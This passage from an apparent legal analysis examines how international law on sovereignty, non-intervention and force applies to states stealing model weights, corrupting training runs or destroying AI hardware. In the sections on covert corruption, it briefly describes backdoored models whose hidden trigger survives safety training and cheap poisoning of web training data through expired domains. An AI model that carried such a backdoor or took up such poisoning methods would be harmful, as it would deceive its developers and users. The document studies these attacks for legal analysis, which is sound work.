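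Most states that accept a rule against violating sovereignty and have addressed its threshold require an intrusion to have some effect. Germany wrote in March 2021 that negligible physical effects, and functional impairments "below a certain impact threshold", do not violate sovereignty by themselves. Canada and the Netherlands have endorsed the Tallinn Manual's approach, and the Czech Republic, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland follow it to some extent. Japan also required some effect in its 2021 submission to the UN.

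Slovenia joined this group in 2026. Its government considers that an operation generally violates sovereignty if it intentionally causes physical damage or injury, a loss of functionality, or interference with governmental functions. It adds that the loss of functionality can be temporary, and that Slovenia's sovereignty covers private as well as public infrastructure. Both points matter to an AI company, and the first goes beyond what the Tallinn experts could agree on in 2017.

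The United Kingdom denies that international law has a rule against violating territorial sovereignty through cyber operations. Its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said so in May 2018, and the government kept to that view in a 2021 submission to the UN and a 2022 speech by another attorney general. It relies instead on a broad reading of the rule against intervention. NATO's 2020 doctrine on cyber operations treats sovereignty as a rule, so the United Kingdom had to add a reservation, as Terry (2024) notes in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*.

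The United States has avoided taking a clear position on whether cyber operations can violate sovereignty. In 2016 the State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, said that operations on computers abroad do not automatically violate international law, and that this is clearest when they have little or no effect. In 2020 the Pentagon's general counsel said the American view had some similarities with the British one. The 2021 national position says that a cyber operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances", but does not say whether sovereignty is the rule it would violate.

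The table applies these four positions to the test operations. It covers sovereignty only, so an operation that does not violate sovereignty may still be unlawful as an intervention or a use of force.

| Operation | Any unauthorized access is enough (France, African Union) | Effects required (Germany, Japan, Slovenia) | No sovereignty rule for cyber operations (United Kingdom) | Uncommitted (United States) |
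|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Violation | Usually no violation | No violation | Probably no violation |
| Covert corruption of training | Violation if State A enters a system | Disputed | No violation | Unclear |
| Shutdown without physical damage | Violation | Probably a violation | No violation | Unclear |
| Hardware destruction by cyber means | Violation | Violation | No separate violation | Probably unlawful, under an unstated rule |
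| Physical strike | Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

The shutdown is only "probably" a violation under the effects test because the Tallinn experts disagreed about temporary losses. A cluster offline for several weeks fits Slovenia's wording and is very likely above Germany's threshold. The physical strike violates sovereignty in every column because British and American doubts concern hacking, and nobody disputes that a missile needs permission to enter another country's airspace.

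### Weight theft as espionage

Weight theft produces the sharpest disagreement because nothing stops working. In Scenario 02, hackers copy more than 10 gigabytes from a foreign ministry while its services continue to run, and the analysis finds no interference with the ministry's functions. There is even less basis for finding interference when the victim is an AI developer, because its model still answers customers as before and the developer is not part of the government.

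On the usual view, international law does not regulate peacetime espionage as such. No general treaty prohibits it, and practically every state does it. A state that catches a foreign spy normally prosecutes or expels the person under its own law. Canada, New Zealand and the United States have said that pure cyber espionage is not in itself internationally wrongful. The Tallinn experts agreed, but added that the method may be unlawful. Most of them also thought that a spying purpose does not excuse an otherwise unlawful act. On that view, if State A's hackers crash the cluster for three weeks while copying the weights, the crash is judged like any other shutdown.

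The legal basis for espionage on foreign territory is less clear. Schmitt and Vihul wrote that such espionage would be lawful only under a customary exception to the sovereignty rule. There is plenty of state practice to support an exception, but little sign that states think they have a right to spy. Schmitt and Vihul quote the American jurist Quincy Wright, who wrote in 1962 that states spy with "a sense of wrong".

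Terry goes further and argues that remote spying is already unlawful. He reasons that State A acts in State B when it copies data from a server there. State B's own police would often need a court order to get the same files, which suggests to him that State A is exercising governmental authority in State B. One could object that police need a warrant to open a safe, yet a burglar who opens one does not usurp their powers. Terry would presumably answer that the intruder here is acting for a government.

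He also points out that trespass does not usually require harm. When a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States in early 2023, American officials called its presence a violation of sovereignty and international law, although they did not claim that it had damaged anything. The comparison is good but imperfect, because the balloon was physically in American airspace and a hacker may never enter the target country.

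Under the African Union's position, unauthorized access alone violates sovereignty. Austria's position of April 2024 is often mentioned alongside it, but its wording is more careful. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *National position of Austria (2024)* says that cyber espionage, "including industrial cyber espionage against corporations", *may* violate sovereignty, but it does not say when. Just Security's *Austria's Progressive Stance on Cyber Operations and International Law* observes that spying on a company neither interferes with government nor damages anything, so Austria must be close to the strict view. The article questions why any other unauthorized access would be different if breaking into a chip manufacturer's network to steal secrets is a breach, and Austria has not explained this.

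In Austria's example, State A spies on State B's foreign ministry, which discovers the intrusion and has to shut down its whole system, set up a temporary replacement and clean the original. Austria calls this a violation of sovereignty. A developer that found State A's hackers in its cluster might well have to do the same, and State B could then complain of a loss of functionality even under an effects test. But the legality of the theft would then depend on the clean-up, which is a problem because a careless developer that changed only a few passwords would leave its government with a weaker case than a careful one.

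Some writers think stealing model weights is too serious to count as ordinary spying. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, compares it with the 2015 theft of background-check records on more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management. American officials suspected China, and a former head of the CIA and NSA called it "honorable espionage work". Kurosaki, a professor of international law at Tohoku University, argues that those records were information about a capability, while model weights are the capability itself. A thief can run the model at once and strip out its safeguards, and the developer can never get the copy back.

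This is a real difference, but Kurosaki overstates it when he writes that a state that loses the asset loses the capability. The developer still has its model. State B has lost the advantage of being the only country with it, and states have lost such advantages to spies before, as with the design of the atomic bomb. A blueprint takes more work to use than a set of weights, but it is not obvious why that should make taking the weights a violation of territorial sovereignty when taking the blueprint was not.

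### Corruption that appears months later

Corrupting a training run changes something in State B, so it is harder to dismiss as spying. Whether it violates sovereignty under an effects test depends on what one thinks State A impaired. If only the chips matter, State A just altered data, since the chips did every calculation they received and need no repair. The Tallinn experts could not agree on whether such an operation violates sovereignty. But a training cluster is meant to produce a working model, and for several months this one did not. If that purpose counts, the operation caused a loss of functionality, as a shutdown would have. Slovenia's test could cover the operation, since State A intended the harm.

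Kurosaki discusses a worse case, in which the attacker poisons the training data so that the model behaves normally until it receives a particular trigger. Researchers have shown that such behavior can survive safety training. He concedes that a model with a hidden flaw is arguably impaired from the start, but says that nobody can demonstrate the impairment until the flaw appears, perhaps years later. A rule that depends on showing effects therefore protects the victim too late.

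Kurosaki conflates two problems, dating a breach and proving it. The date of a breach does not depend on when the victim finds out. If State A corrupts a training run in March and the developer discovers this in December, State A was responsible from March. Proof is the more serious problem. Training runs often go badly for ordinary reasons, and under an effects test State B has to show that the intrusion caused the poor result. Under the strict view, State B only has to show that State A got in, and it may be able to do so from server logs long before anyone understands what happened to the model. Neither view helps State B if nobody notices the intrusion.

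The strict view also has a gap. Kurosaki mentions research showing that an attacker could have poisoned part of some major training datasets for as little as $60 by buying expired web addresses that the datasets still pointed to and putting new content there. The attacker never enters the developer's network, because the developer downloads the poisoned material itself, so the African Union's prohibition of unauthorized access would not obviously apply. France's position might apply, because it covers effects on French territory as well as attacks on French systems.

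### Kurosaki's paradox

In Kurosaki's account, several governments have put themselves in an awkward position by declining to call unlawful the kind of quiet intrusion that most threatens their AI assets. The United Kingdom rejected a sovereignty rule, and the United States avoided accepting one, largely so that their intelligence agencies could keep entering foreign networks. Both governments now treat AI as a strategic asset, and a British action plan describes AI computing infrastructure in those terms. In the United States, the Biden administration put export controls on advanced model weights. The Trump administration rescinded those controls in May 2025, but an executive order of June 2026 directs federal agencies to prioritize defending AI systems.

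A state may take countermeasures only in response to a breach of international law. If State A copies an American developer's weights and the United States cannot name the rule that State A broke, it is limited to measures that are lawful even without a breach, such as sanctions, expulsions and criminal charges. Its allies can impose sanctions too, but they have no shared legal finding to base a joint response on.

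In 2018, a few months after denying that cyber operations could violate a rule of sovereignty, the United Kingdom accused Russian military intelligence of cyberattacks "in flagrant violation of international law". Kenny asks which rule the United Kingdom thought Russia had violated. AI is a newer target, and valuable enough that a government might want a better answer to that question.

Kurosaki is right that the gap in the law exists, but it is narrower than his argument sometimes suggests. It covers the theft of model weights and some covert corruption. An operation that destroys a developer's hardware falls outside it, because even governments that reject a sovereignty rule accept the rules on intervention and force. The United States also punished North Korea for the Sony hack without identifying a rule that the hack had broken.

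Kurosaki treats the American export controls and similar policies as implicit claims that stealing or poisoning AI systems is wrongful, but a state can want to protect something without believing that international law forbids others to take it. Governments have long guarded military secrets with severe criminal laws, while accepting that rivals would try to steal them and trying to steal their rivals' secrets in return.

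A strict rule would also bind the states that adopted it. If the United States declared that any unauthorized access to a foreign AI developer is unlawful, it would need a legal excuse to enter a Chinese developer's network, even to find out whether a project was dangerous. A government that thinks it may one day have to corrupt a rival's training run has a reason to keep the law vague. Kurosaki says the United States can't put off the choice much longer, but does not say it should adopt the strict view.

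### Whether custom is moving toward the strict view

The weakest step in Kurosaki's argument is his claim that customary law appears to be moving toward the strict view. The best evidence for this claim is the African Union's position, because more than a quarter of UN members belong to the Union. But the African Union noted that its views "may further evolve" and encouraged its members to publish their own. France and Iran also take the strict view, though France qualifies it as already mentioned. Austria says only that espionage may violate sovereignty, and Costa Rica says that it may in some circumstances.

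China and Russia would matter a great deal, since the ICJ gives special weight to the practice of states whose interests a rule particularly affects. Terry counts both as supporters because they objected to a provision of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime that sometimes lets one state access data in another without that state's consent. This is weak evidence, because a government can refuse to let foreign police search its computers without thinking that all remote spying is illegal. China has said more directly that no state should engage in cyber espionage, including stealing important data, but other governments regularly accuse it of doing so on a very large scale.

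Kurosaki replies, citing the *Nicaragua* judgment, that a state does not weaken a rule by breaking it and denying the conduct. That is true of existing rules, but a new customary rule also requires a general practice consistent with it. States that intrude and then deny it are not refraining from intrusion, and spies deny what they do whether or not it is legal. Kenny points out that intelligence agencies keep a constant presence in foreign networks, so the strict view would put most cyber-capable states in permanent violation of each other's sovereignty.

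France does not seem to have kept to its own rule either. In 2020 its police sent a malicious update to more than 60,000 encrypted phones in at least 120 countries to read criminals' messages, apparently without those countries' consent. The operation would probably violate the Tallinn Manual's version of the rule too, because police work is a governmental function.

The most recent statements also weigh against Kurosaki's conclusion. Slovenia chose an effects test over the strict view in 2026. *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, published by ComplexDiscovery, describes an analysis by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu of the positions NATO members had published by the start of 2026. Of the 32 members, 27 had stated a position, individually or through the European Union's declaration. Most accepted that sovereignty is a rule, and most would probably not find a violation where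 the effects were negligible. The two lawyers warn that a state's silence on a point is not agreement, and NATO members are only some of the world's states. But they include several of the states most able to carry out these operations.

All these statements also serve political purposes. Vihul said on an e-Governance Academy podcast that some governments use them for deterrence, to show adversaries their red lines. A government with few hackers gives up little by announcing a strict rule, so its statement is perhaps weaker evidence of the rule it would accept if it had more.

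Terry makes a stronger argument, which does not depend on any change in customary law. In his view, the old rule of territorial sovereignty applied to computers automatically and never required harm. Those who want a harm threshold must therefore show that states have created an exception, and they cannot, because the African Union opposes one. Corn and Taylor would instead place the burden of proof on whoever claims that the rule extends to harmless hacking. Each side wins if the other bears that burden, so counting position papers has not settled the dispute.

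Since 2017 states have clearly moved toward accepting that sovereignty is a rule, and few share the United Kingdom's view that it is not. They have not moved together toward dropping the requirement of harm. For now, State A can expect an African government to call weight theft unlawful, but the theft would not violate sovereignty under the tests that several European governments have stated. The United States could shift the law more than most states could, as a leading power in both AI and espionage, but it would then have to give up operations it values or continue them anyway, as France did.

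## When sabotage is a prohibited intervention

Even governments that doubt whether a hack can violate sovereignty accept that states must not intervene in each other's affairs. But the rule of non-intervention is harder to break than a rule of sovereignty would be, because an intervention has to be coercive. An operation can be hostile and expensive for its target without being coercive, and states have never agreed on what coercion is.

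### The *Nicaragua* test

The standard definition comes from paragraph 205 of the International Court of Justice's 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment. A prohibited intervention concerns a matter that the target state is entitled to decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy, and uses coercion in regard to that choice. The Court called coercion the "very essence" of prohibited intervention but did not define it.

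The Court held that the United States had clearly breached the principle of non-intervention by supplying the contras with money, training, weapons, intelligence and logistical support. The United States had also stopped its economic aid to Nicaragua, cut the country's sugar quota by 90 percent and imposed a trade embargo. Nicaragua's lawyers conceded that some of these economic measures were lawful on their own, but argued that together they amounted to intervention. The Court disagreed in a single sentence and gave no reasons. Sabotage of an AI developer partly resembles both the economic measures and the support for the contras. It hurts an industry, as an embargo does, but State A does it covertly and inside State B, which is more like arming rebels.

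### Private research and the state's own decisions

The rule against intervention protects only states. Pressure on a company breaks it only if State A is using the company to put pressure on State B's government. A lawyer therefore has to identify a decision of State B's that the operation affected, and showing that a developer lost the freedom to train its model is not enough.

A matter belongs to a state's reserved domain if international law leaves the state some discretion over it, even if other aspects of it are regulated. Governments decide for themselves whose equipment goes into their telephone networks, and by the same reasoning they decide whether to fund, license or restrict AI developers. No general treaty limits how capable a model may be. In *Nicaragua*, the United States complained that Nicaragua's military buildup was excessive, and the International Court of Justice answered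 that no rule limits a state's armaments except the rules it has accepted. By analogy, a state can presumably choose how much computing power its companies may use.

Some governments, including Australia and New Zealand, define the protected area more narrowly, as inherently sovereign matters or functions. This definition excludes training a commercial chatbot but very probably includes setting a country's AI policy.

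Suppose that State B has a national plan to produce a leading model by a certain year, and that it pays the developer to train it. State A's sabotage then prevents State B's government from getting a model it had decided to produce. If State B instead has no plan and treats AI like any other business, it has still made a choice, and the *Nicaragua* judgment expressly lists the choice of an economic system among the protected ones. The sabotage does not defeat that choice, though, because State B wanted companies to compete and they still do.

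It is a little odd that a government that directs its industry gets more protection than one that leaves it alone. One could reply that State B chose to leave its market alone, and no longer has that market if a foreign intelligence service decides which companies may finish a training run. This reply is convincing for a long campaign against a whole industry, but much less so for one spoiled training run.

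The pure market case may also be rare. Kurosaki cites a count by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, which found nearly 130 national initiatives across more than 50 countries by January 2026 to build AI capabilities free of foreign control. The United States and the United Kingdom have both published AI action plans. But a plan that merely praises the AI industry does not make every company in it an instrument of government policy.

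### Compulsion and control

On one account, coercion means compelling a government to change a decision. One state makes a demand and threatens harm, and the other must choose between complying and risking the harm. Saudi Arabia and its allies put this kind of pressure on Qatar in 2017, when they cut off trade and flights and presented thirteen demands, including the closure of the television network Al Jazeera. The Dutch government defines coercion in these terms, as making a state act, or refrain from acting, against its will.

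On the other account, coercion means taking away a government's control over a matter, with or without a demand. The usual example is a hacker who alters the vote count in an election. Many states describe some operations of this kind as prohibited interventions, which is hard to explain on the compulsion account because the hacker makes no threat and the government does not change its mind. The *Nicaragua* judgment gives some support to both accounts, because the Court found that the United States meant to coerce Nicaragua's government, but the Court did not make the breach depend on a particular demand.

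The two accounts differ on secret sabotage. If State B's government never learns that State A corrupted a training run, nobody has pressed it to do anything, so on the compulsion account it has not been coerced. On the control account, its ignorance makes no difference. An election hack works best when nobody notices it, so it would be strange if it counted as an intervention only once discovered. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts also thought that the victim need not know, although they defined coercion in terms of forcing a state to act involuntarily, which is closer to the compulsion account.

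The control account probably better fits what states now say, but it could easily cover too much. American export controls on advanced chips are designed to hold back China's chip industry, and they reduce the Chinese government's control over that industry's future. If any loss of control were enough, the export controls would be an intervention. The United States would not accept that conclusion, which would also be hard to reconcile with the Court's finding on the embargo against Nicaragua.

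Requiring intent narrows this account of coercion somewhat. According to CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*, coercion must be intentional and causally linked to the target state's affairs, and it does not include purposeless nuisance. New Zealand adds that intent can sometimes be inferred from effects. But the intent requirement does not exclude export controls, because states intend their effects.

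Another possible limit is to count an act as coercive only if it is already unlawful for some other reason. This would separate a hack from an export control, since states are mostly free to decide what they sell. But on the United Kingdom's view that no sovereignty rule applies to hacking, quietly corrupting a training run breaks no other rule, so it could never be coercive under this approach. The United Kingdom and several other states look instead at the scale and severity of the effects, but they have not said how severe the effects must be. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, Denmark has pointed out that neither treaties nor customary law define coercion. One scholarly proposal would require pressure comparable in scale and effects to an unlawful use of force, which would exclude nearly all hacking.

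### The British list of sectors

The United Kingdom has tried to make the rule more concrete with examples. In her 2022 speech *International Law in Future Frontiers*, Braverman, then British attorney general, adopted the control account. On this view, an intervention is unlawful if it deprives a state of its "freedom of control" over matters it may decide freely, even if no one can identify a specific act the state was forced to take.

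Braverman's speech then covered four sectors in which disruption by another state could be unlawful. In medical care, her examples include shutting down hospital computers or ambulance dispatch. In energy, they include stopping power plants or cutting off electricity to homes. Economic stability covers a state's ability to conduct monetary policy and raise taxes, and the systems that support lending, saving and insurance across the economy. For democratic processes, her examples concern vote counting and voter registration.

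Braverman's list does not include AI, but she described it as non-exhaustive. The closest sector is economic stability, because she referred to a state's freedom to manage its domestic economy. A single company's training run, however, is very different from a central bank or a national insurance system, and stopping it interrupts no service that people already use. Shutting down a model that the whole country's payments depended on would be much closer to the British examples, but the coercion would then come from the loss of payments.

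Whether sabotage is a prohibited intervention can also depend on the target. Hendrycks and colleagues mention two ways to disrupt a data center openly, attacking the system that cools its chips or attacking a nearby power plant. Both might delay the developer by the same number of weeks. But if the plant also supplies a town, attacking it clearly fits the British examples about energy, while attacking the cooling system may not be an intervention at all.

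Kurosaki argues that the British approach covers neither the theft of model weights nor the poisoning of training data. He reasons that theft does not compel a government to change its decisions, and that secretly altering data does not take away its freedom to choose policy. The first argument uses the compulsion test, which the British speech had expressly gone beyond, though theft would probably not meet the control test either. His conclusion about poisoning is too broad. If State B's government has decided to build a model for its own use and State A makes sure that it never works, State B can still choose a policy but cannot carry it out, which is much the same effect as that of an altered vote count.

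CCDCOE's *Scenario 23* analyzes a similar case during a pandemic. Hackers working for a neighboring state copy eight months of vaccine research from a state-run hospital, and a two-day attack then blocks the hospital's website, so people cannot book virus tests or see their results. Copying the research is not coercive, because the hospital can still use all of it. Blocking the website is an intervention on the more widely held view, because the hospital was the country's main testing center and the health ministry's pandemic plan depended on it. Although two days were enough in that case, an AI developer could be offline for much longer without affecting any government plan.

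### Corn and Jensen on sabotaging China's data

In *"Attacking" Big Data* (2023), Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen asked whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data that China uses to develop AI. They concluded that carefully designed operations might break neither the prohibition of force nor the rule of non-intervention, though they did not recommend any. They set out the main steps of their argument in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. Corn and Robert Taylor had previously argued that sovereignty is only a principle.

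The strategic argument for data poisoning is that China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030 and has an advantage because it collects data on an enormous scale. AI systems depend on their data, so poisoning it could slow China down without force. The claim about China's advantage now looks weaker. If the American accusations of distillation are right, some of the data that Chinese companies most wanted came from outside China.

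Corn and Jensen argue that poisoning data is unlikely to be a use of force, and they are probably right about most cases. To show that states use sabotage outside war, they cite Germany's destruction of a munitions depot in New York harbor in 1916, before the United States entered the First World War, and a Soviet pipeline disaster in the 1980s, which they attribute to software that the United States had tampered with. Both examples involve a great deal of physical damage, so they do little to support the argument about data. The examples are also weak evidence of a legal right to commit sabotage, because states that keep their sabotage secret offer no reasons for it, legal or political. In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice considered whether states that intervened abroad had claimed a new right to do so, and found that they had offered political reasons rather than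 legal ones.

Cyber sabotage can be unlawful even though international law has no specific rule against it. A state that sends police to arrest someone abroad, for example, violates sovereignty even if no rule addresses the method they use. International law has no specific rule against espionage either, but the comparison is imperfect because sabotage damages the data.

The main gap is their treatment of sovereignty. The abstract lists it among the chapter's subjects, but in their summary for the Lieber Institute they discuss force and intervention and then conclude, without addressing sovereignty, that some operations "would not otherwise be barred by international law". That conclusion is consistent with Corn's view of sovereignty but not with the African Union's, and perhaps not with Slovenia's if the poisoning ruins a model.

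On intervention, they argue that the intended outcome matters most. The operation may be coercive if the United States intends to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative. Corrupting the data is not decisive in itself. Whether the data is public or private makes little difference to coercion, though it may affect whether the operation touches China's reserved domain. This is a sensible way to handle private companies, because it avoids giving a government data set automatic protection and a company's data set none.

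But one can describe the same intention in several ways. An American officer might intend to make one data set useless, to delay one company's model, or to keep China from carrying out its national AI strategy. The last is much the closest to coercion, and it is also Corn and Jensen's reason for considering sabotage. They could answer that China has a right to pursue its strategy but no right to succeed, and that a poisoned data set leaves it free to try again. That is a good answer for a single operation, but it becomes weaker as the sabotage becomes more effective, because a campaign that reliably defeats every attempt leaves China with little more than the right to keep trying.

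Their argument also depends on precision, since only carefully crafted tools could stay below the legal thresholds. But they quote an American commission's finding that small changes to data can have large effects on an AI system. If the poisoned data spreads to a hospital's software, or to a company in a third country, the result may be far worse than planned. Whether an unplanned effect can be coercive is disputed, but it could violate sovereignty either way.

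Corn and Jensen concede that China's AI research is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack or a use of force, and that in most cases it is not an intervention against the United States either. The United States would therefore usually have no earlier breach to respond to, so the sabotage would have to be lawful in itself.

### The five operations under both accounts

The table covers cases in which State A makes no explicit demand. For the control account, it lists purely commercial projects separately from those that State B's government relies on to carry out a policy.

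| Operation | Compulsion account | Control account, commercial project | Control account, project central to government policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Not an intervention | Not an intervention | Probably not |
| Covert corruption of training | Not an intervention | Probably not | Probably, if the setback is serious |
| Shutdown without physical damage | Only if it conveys a demand | Probably not | Arguable |
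| Hardware destruction by cyber means | Only if it conveys a demand | Arguable | Probably |
| Physical strike | Probably, since State B would take it as a demand to stop | Probably | Intervention |

Stealing model weights comes closest to intervention if the developer's home state restricts their export, because the theft defeats that state's decision about who may have them. But states also steal each other's classified documents despite similar restrictions, and governments do not usually call that intervention.

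Under the control account, covert corruption can be more serious than an open shutdown, because it delays a government waiting for the model by months rather than weeks. The length of the delay also matters when State A destroys chips. State B keeps control of its program if it can buy replacements within a month, but the same damage might end the program if export controls prevent it from buying any.

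If a publicly visible shutdown follows months of complaints from State A about a particular model, State B's government will probably understand what State A wants, and the operation could be coercive on the compulsion account too. The physical strike is the easiest case, since the International Court of Justice considered coercion "particularly obvious" when an intervention uses force. In that case, though, the prohibition of force matters more than the rule of non-intervention.

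### An open demand to stop

Now suppose that State A sends State B's government a note. It must stop the developer's training run by the end of the month, or State A will corrupt the run. This is coercion in its most familiar form, a demand about a matter that State B may decide freely, with serious harm attached. State A may have broken the rule as soon as it sends the note, even if it never touches a computer. On most views, it does not matter whether State B gives in. The US Defense Department's general counsel has argued that a requirement of success would penalize states with good defenses, because an operation they managed to resist would not count as an intervention. Nor does it help State A that it was bluffing, since the threat puts the same pressure on State B either way. (If State A threatens force, the UN Charter prohibits the threat as well.)

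The compulsion account fits deterrence poorly. Barnett and Scher describe a "Threat of Sabotage" regime in which the threat alone might lead countries to police themselves and avoid provocative AI development. A government that holds back its own developers because a rival has threatened to sabotage them is doing what the rival compelled it to do. On the compulsion account, then, a state that warns its rival first may be intervening, while a state that secretly ruins a training run is not, even though the warning gives the target a chance to avoid the damage. The control account partly resolves this inconsistency because it can cover the secret operation too.

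State A might try to avoid the problem by writing to the developer instead of the government. That would raise the same doubt as the Sony hack, in which the pressure fell on a studio. But if the developer is carrying out a government program, threatening the company is a fairly obvious way to pressure the government. State A can also express its concerns without coercion, by sharing evidence that the model is dangerous or offering to help test it.

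If State B had agreed by treaty not to train models above a certain size, it would no longer be free to decide whether to train a larger one. State A could then press it to comply without breaching the rule of non-intervention, though sabotage might still violate sovereignty or the prohibition on the use of force.

### Whether good intentions help

A safety motive does not by itself make coercion lawful. The UN General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations, on which the *Nicaragua* judgment draws, prohibits intervention "for any reason whatever". A state must intend to coerce, but its motive need not be bad. If State A corrupts a training run to stop State B's AI program, it intends to coerce State B, whether it does so to protect humanity or its own market share.

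In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice held that several worthy purposes did not justify US actions against Nicaragua. The United States said it was trying to stop arms from reaching rebels in El Salvador. The Court held that even if this had been its only aim, backing an armed group that wanted to overthrow the Nicaraguan government would still have been an intervention. It also held that concern for human rights could not justify mining ports and destroying oil installations. The United States complained about Nicaragua's military buildup too, but the Court found no rule that entitled it to act on that complaint. This is the closest of the three to a complaint about dangerous AI, since in both cases one state objects to how powerful another is becoming.

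State A's best argument is that State B is not free to breach its international obligations. If State B's armed forces were spreading calls for genocide online, for example, a cyber operation that stopped them would not intervene in a matter that State B may decide for itself. State A could similarly argue that State B, by failing to restrain a reckless developer, is breaching a duty to prevent serious harm to other countries. But a duty to take reasonable precautions normally leaves a government to choose which ones. State A might be able to insist that State B do something about the danger, but it could not insist on a shutdown unless nothing less would meet the duty. It would also act at its own risk, because a sincere but mistaken view of State B's obligations does not take the matter out of State B's reserved domain.

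There are also practical reasons to be wary of benevolent sabotage. In a note for the *Harvard International Law Journal*, Wu argues that "paternalistic interference" deserves closer legal scrutiny than it gets, even without force, because states often use high-minded reasons to cover their own interests. A government that sabotages a rival's model in the name of safety while training a similar one at home would find it especially hard to show that safety was its motive.

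## When sabotage becomes a use of force

Even a government that sees no sovereignty rule in cyberspace, and no coercion in one spoiled training run, accepts the prohibition of force. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the purposes of the United Nations. Customary law contains the same prohibition. *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024) reports that no state denies that the prohibition applies to cyber operations. (*Jus ad bellum* is the law on when states may resort to force.) States disagree about which cyber operations amount to force.

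The drafting history weighs against any argument by State A that ruining a company's computers is not a use of force because it takes no territory and topples no government. *Cyber Operations and the Jus ad Bellum Revisited* (Schmitt, 2011) explains that the drafters added the words about the purposes of the United Nations so that nobody would read the mention of territory and independence as a limit. Private ownership does not help State A either. Iran's armed forces declared in 2020 that the prohibition protects vital infrastructure whether it is public or private, and Norway's examples of possible force include sabotage of private power grids.

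### Scale and effects

The Charter does not define force. At the drafting conference in 1945, states rejected a proposal to include economic pressure, and they did so again while negotiating the 1970 declaration on friendly relations. An embargo that bankrupts an AI developer is therefore not force. But during the later negotiations, states also rejected proposals to limit the word to armed force. In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice treated arming and training the contras as a use of force, but not merely funding them. Schmitt concludes that the threshold is somewhere between economic pressure and physical harm.

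In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that the Charter's rules apply to any use of force, "regardless of the weapons employed". Malware can therefore be an instrument of force, but this does not establish which uses of it qualify. Under Rule 69 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a cyber operation is a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would be one. The phrase "scale and effects" comes from the *Nicaragua* judgment, where the Court used it to identify armed attacks, a narrower category. Schmitt and Pakkam found that no state had objected to the manual's broader use of the phrase and that many had adopted the test, as NATO has in its cyber doctrine. The African Union explains that scale covers how long an attack lasts, what and where its targets are, and the weapons used, while effects are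 the extent of the damage.

Governments have mostly illustrated the test with disasters. In 2012, the United States gave the examples of a nuclear meltdown, a dam opened above a populated area, and plane crashes caused by disabling air traffic control, according to CCDCOE's *Use of force*. Israel's example is a train collision.

Of the five test operations, the physical strike is the kind of act that the others must resemble to count as a use of force. Destroying hardware by cyber means fits the test well, since a missile that ruined the same chips would plainly be force. However, the United States looks for "significant destruction" when the means are digital, whereas a missile that destroys one rack of servers is still a use of force. Remotely ruining ten thousand chips would very probably meet the US standard, but ruining ten might not. No government has said where between those numbers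 the line falls.

### Force and armed attack

Article 51 allows self-defense against an "armed attack", which most states think means something graver than a use of force. They follow the *Nicaragua* judgment, which reserved the term for the "most grave forms" of force. On this view, State A can break Article 2(4) without giving State B the right to use force in return. State B may still expel diplomats, impose sanctions or take countermeasures.

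The United States considers any unlawful use of force an armed attack, to which the victim may respond with whatever force is necessary and proportionate. Schmitt and Pakkam found no other state that had publicly taken this position on cyber operations. The position would also apply to American sabotage. If American hackers destroyed a Chinese developer's chips and this was a use of force, the American doctrine would entitle China to respond with force, including against targets in the United States. Under the majority view, China's right to do so would depend on how grave the damage was.

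States that accept a gap between uses of force and armed attacks generally apply the scale and effects test to both, but more strictly to armed attacks. The Tallinn experts thought a victim may add together related operations by the same attacker, and France, Singapore and NATO agree. State A might therefore reach the armed attack threshold by ruining a few hundred chips every month, even if no single month's damage would be enough.

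### Stuxnet

The closest precedent for the fourth test operation is Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. It infected the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and changed the speed of the centrifuges until they failed, while showing the operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 centrifuges. Press reports have attributed the worm to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged it.

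Hendrycks and colleagues compare the covert sabotage in their plan to Stuxnet. The comparison is legally awkward, because the experts who wrote the first Tallinn Manual agreed unanimously that Stuxnet was a use of force, since it broke machines. Only some of them thought the damage was grave enough to make it an armed attack as well.

The MAIM ladder ranks cyber operations differently from the law. Hendrycks and colleagues put cyberattacks that make chips fail more often on the covert rung, alongside weight theft, and put deleting a developer's code one rung higher because the developer would notice. But secrecy makes no difference under Article 2(4). A hidden operation that burns out thousands of chips is much more likely to be a use of force than an open one that erases files.

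Corn and Jensen note that no state has publicly called Stuxnet a use of force. In 2021, Brazil wrote that it was generally understood that no state had yet accused another of violating the prohibition on the use of force through a cyberattack.

This silence shows that the experts based their conclusion on older law, not on what states have said about real cases. It also suggests that a government may prefer not to invoke the Charter even after considerable physical damage, so State B might well stay silent about its developer's chips too.

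States' silence about Stuxnet does not prove that they consider such operations lawful. Silence counts as acceptance only if the state was in a position to react. Iran did not know at first why its centrifuges were failing, and later it had reasons to play down the damage. Schmitt writes that states may also avoid the word "force" for fear of escalation, since a government that uses the word will have to explain how it intends to respond. Those who released the worm did not claim a legal right to do so. Iran's 2020 declaration treats cyber operations that cause widespread and grave material damage as force, which would arguably cover Stuxnet.

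A state that did the same to an AI developer would also have a weaker political case. By 2010 the UN Security Council had ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. The attackers' governments could cite that order, although it did not authorize anyone to break the centrifuges. No comparable order forbids training AI models.

### The eight factors

Stuxnet is a fairly easy case under Article 2(4) because it caused physical damage. Lawyers have much less guidance when a cyber operation causes none. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, there are no internationally accepted criteria for deciding when a cyberattack is a use of force equivalent to an armed attack.

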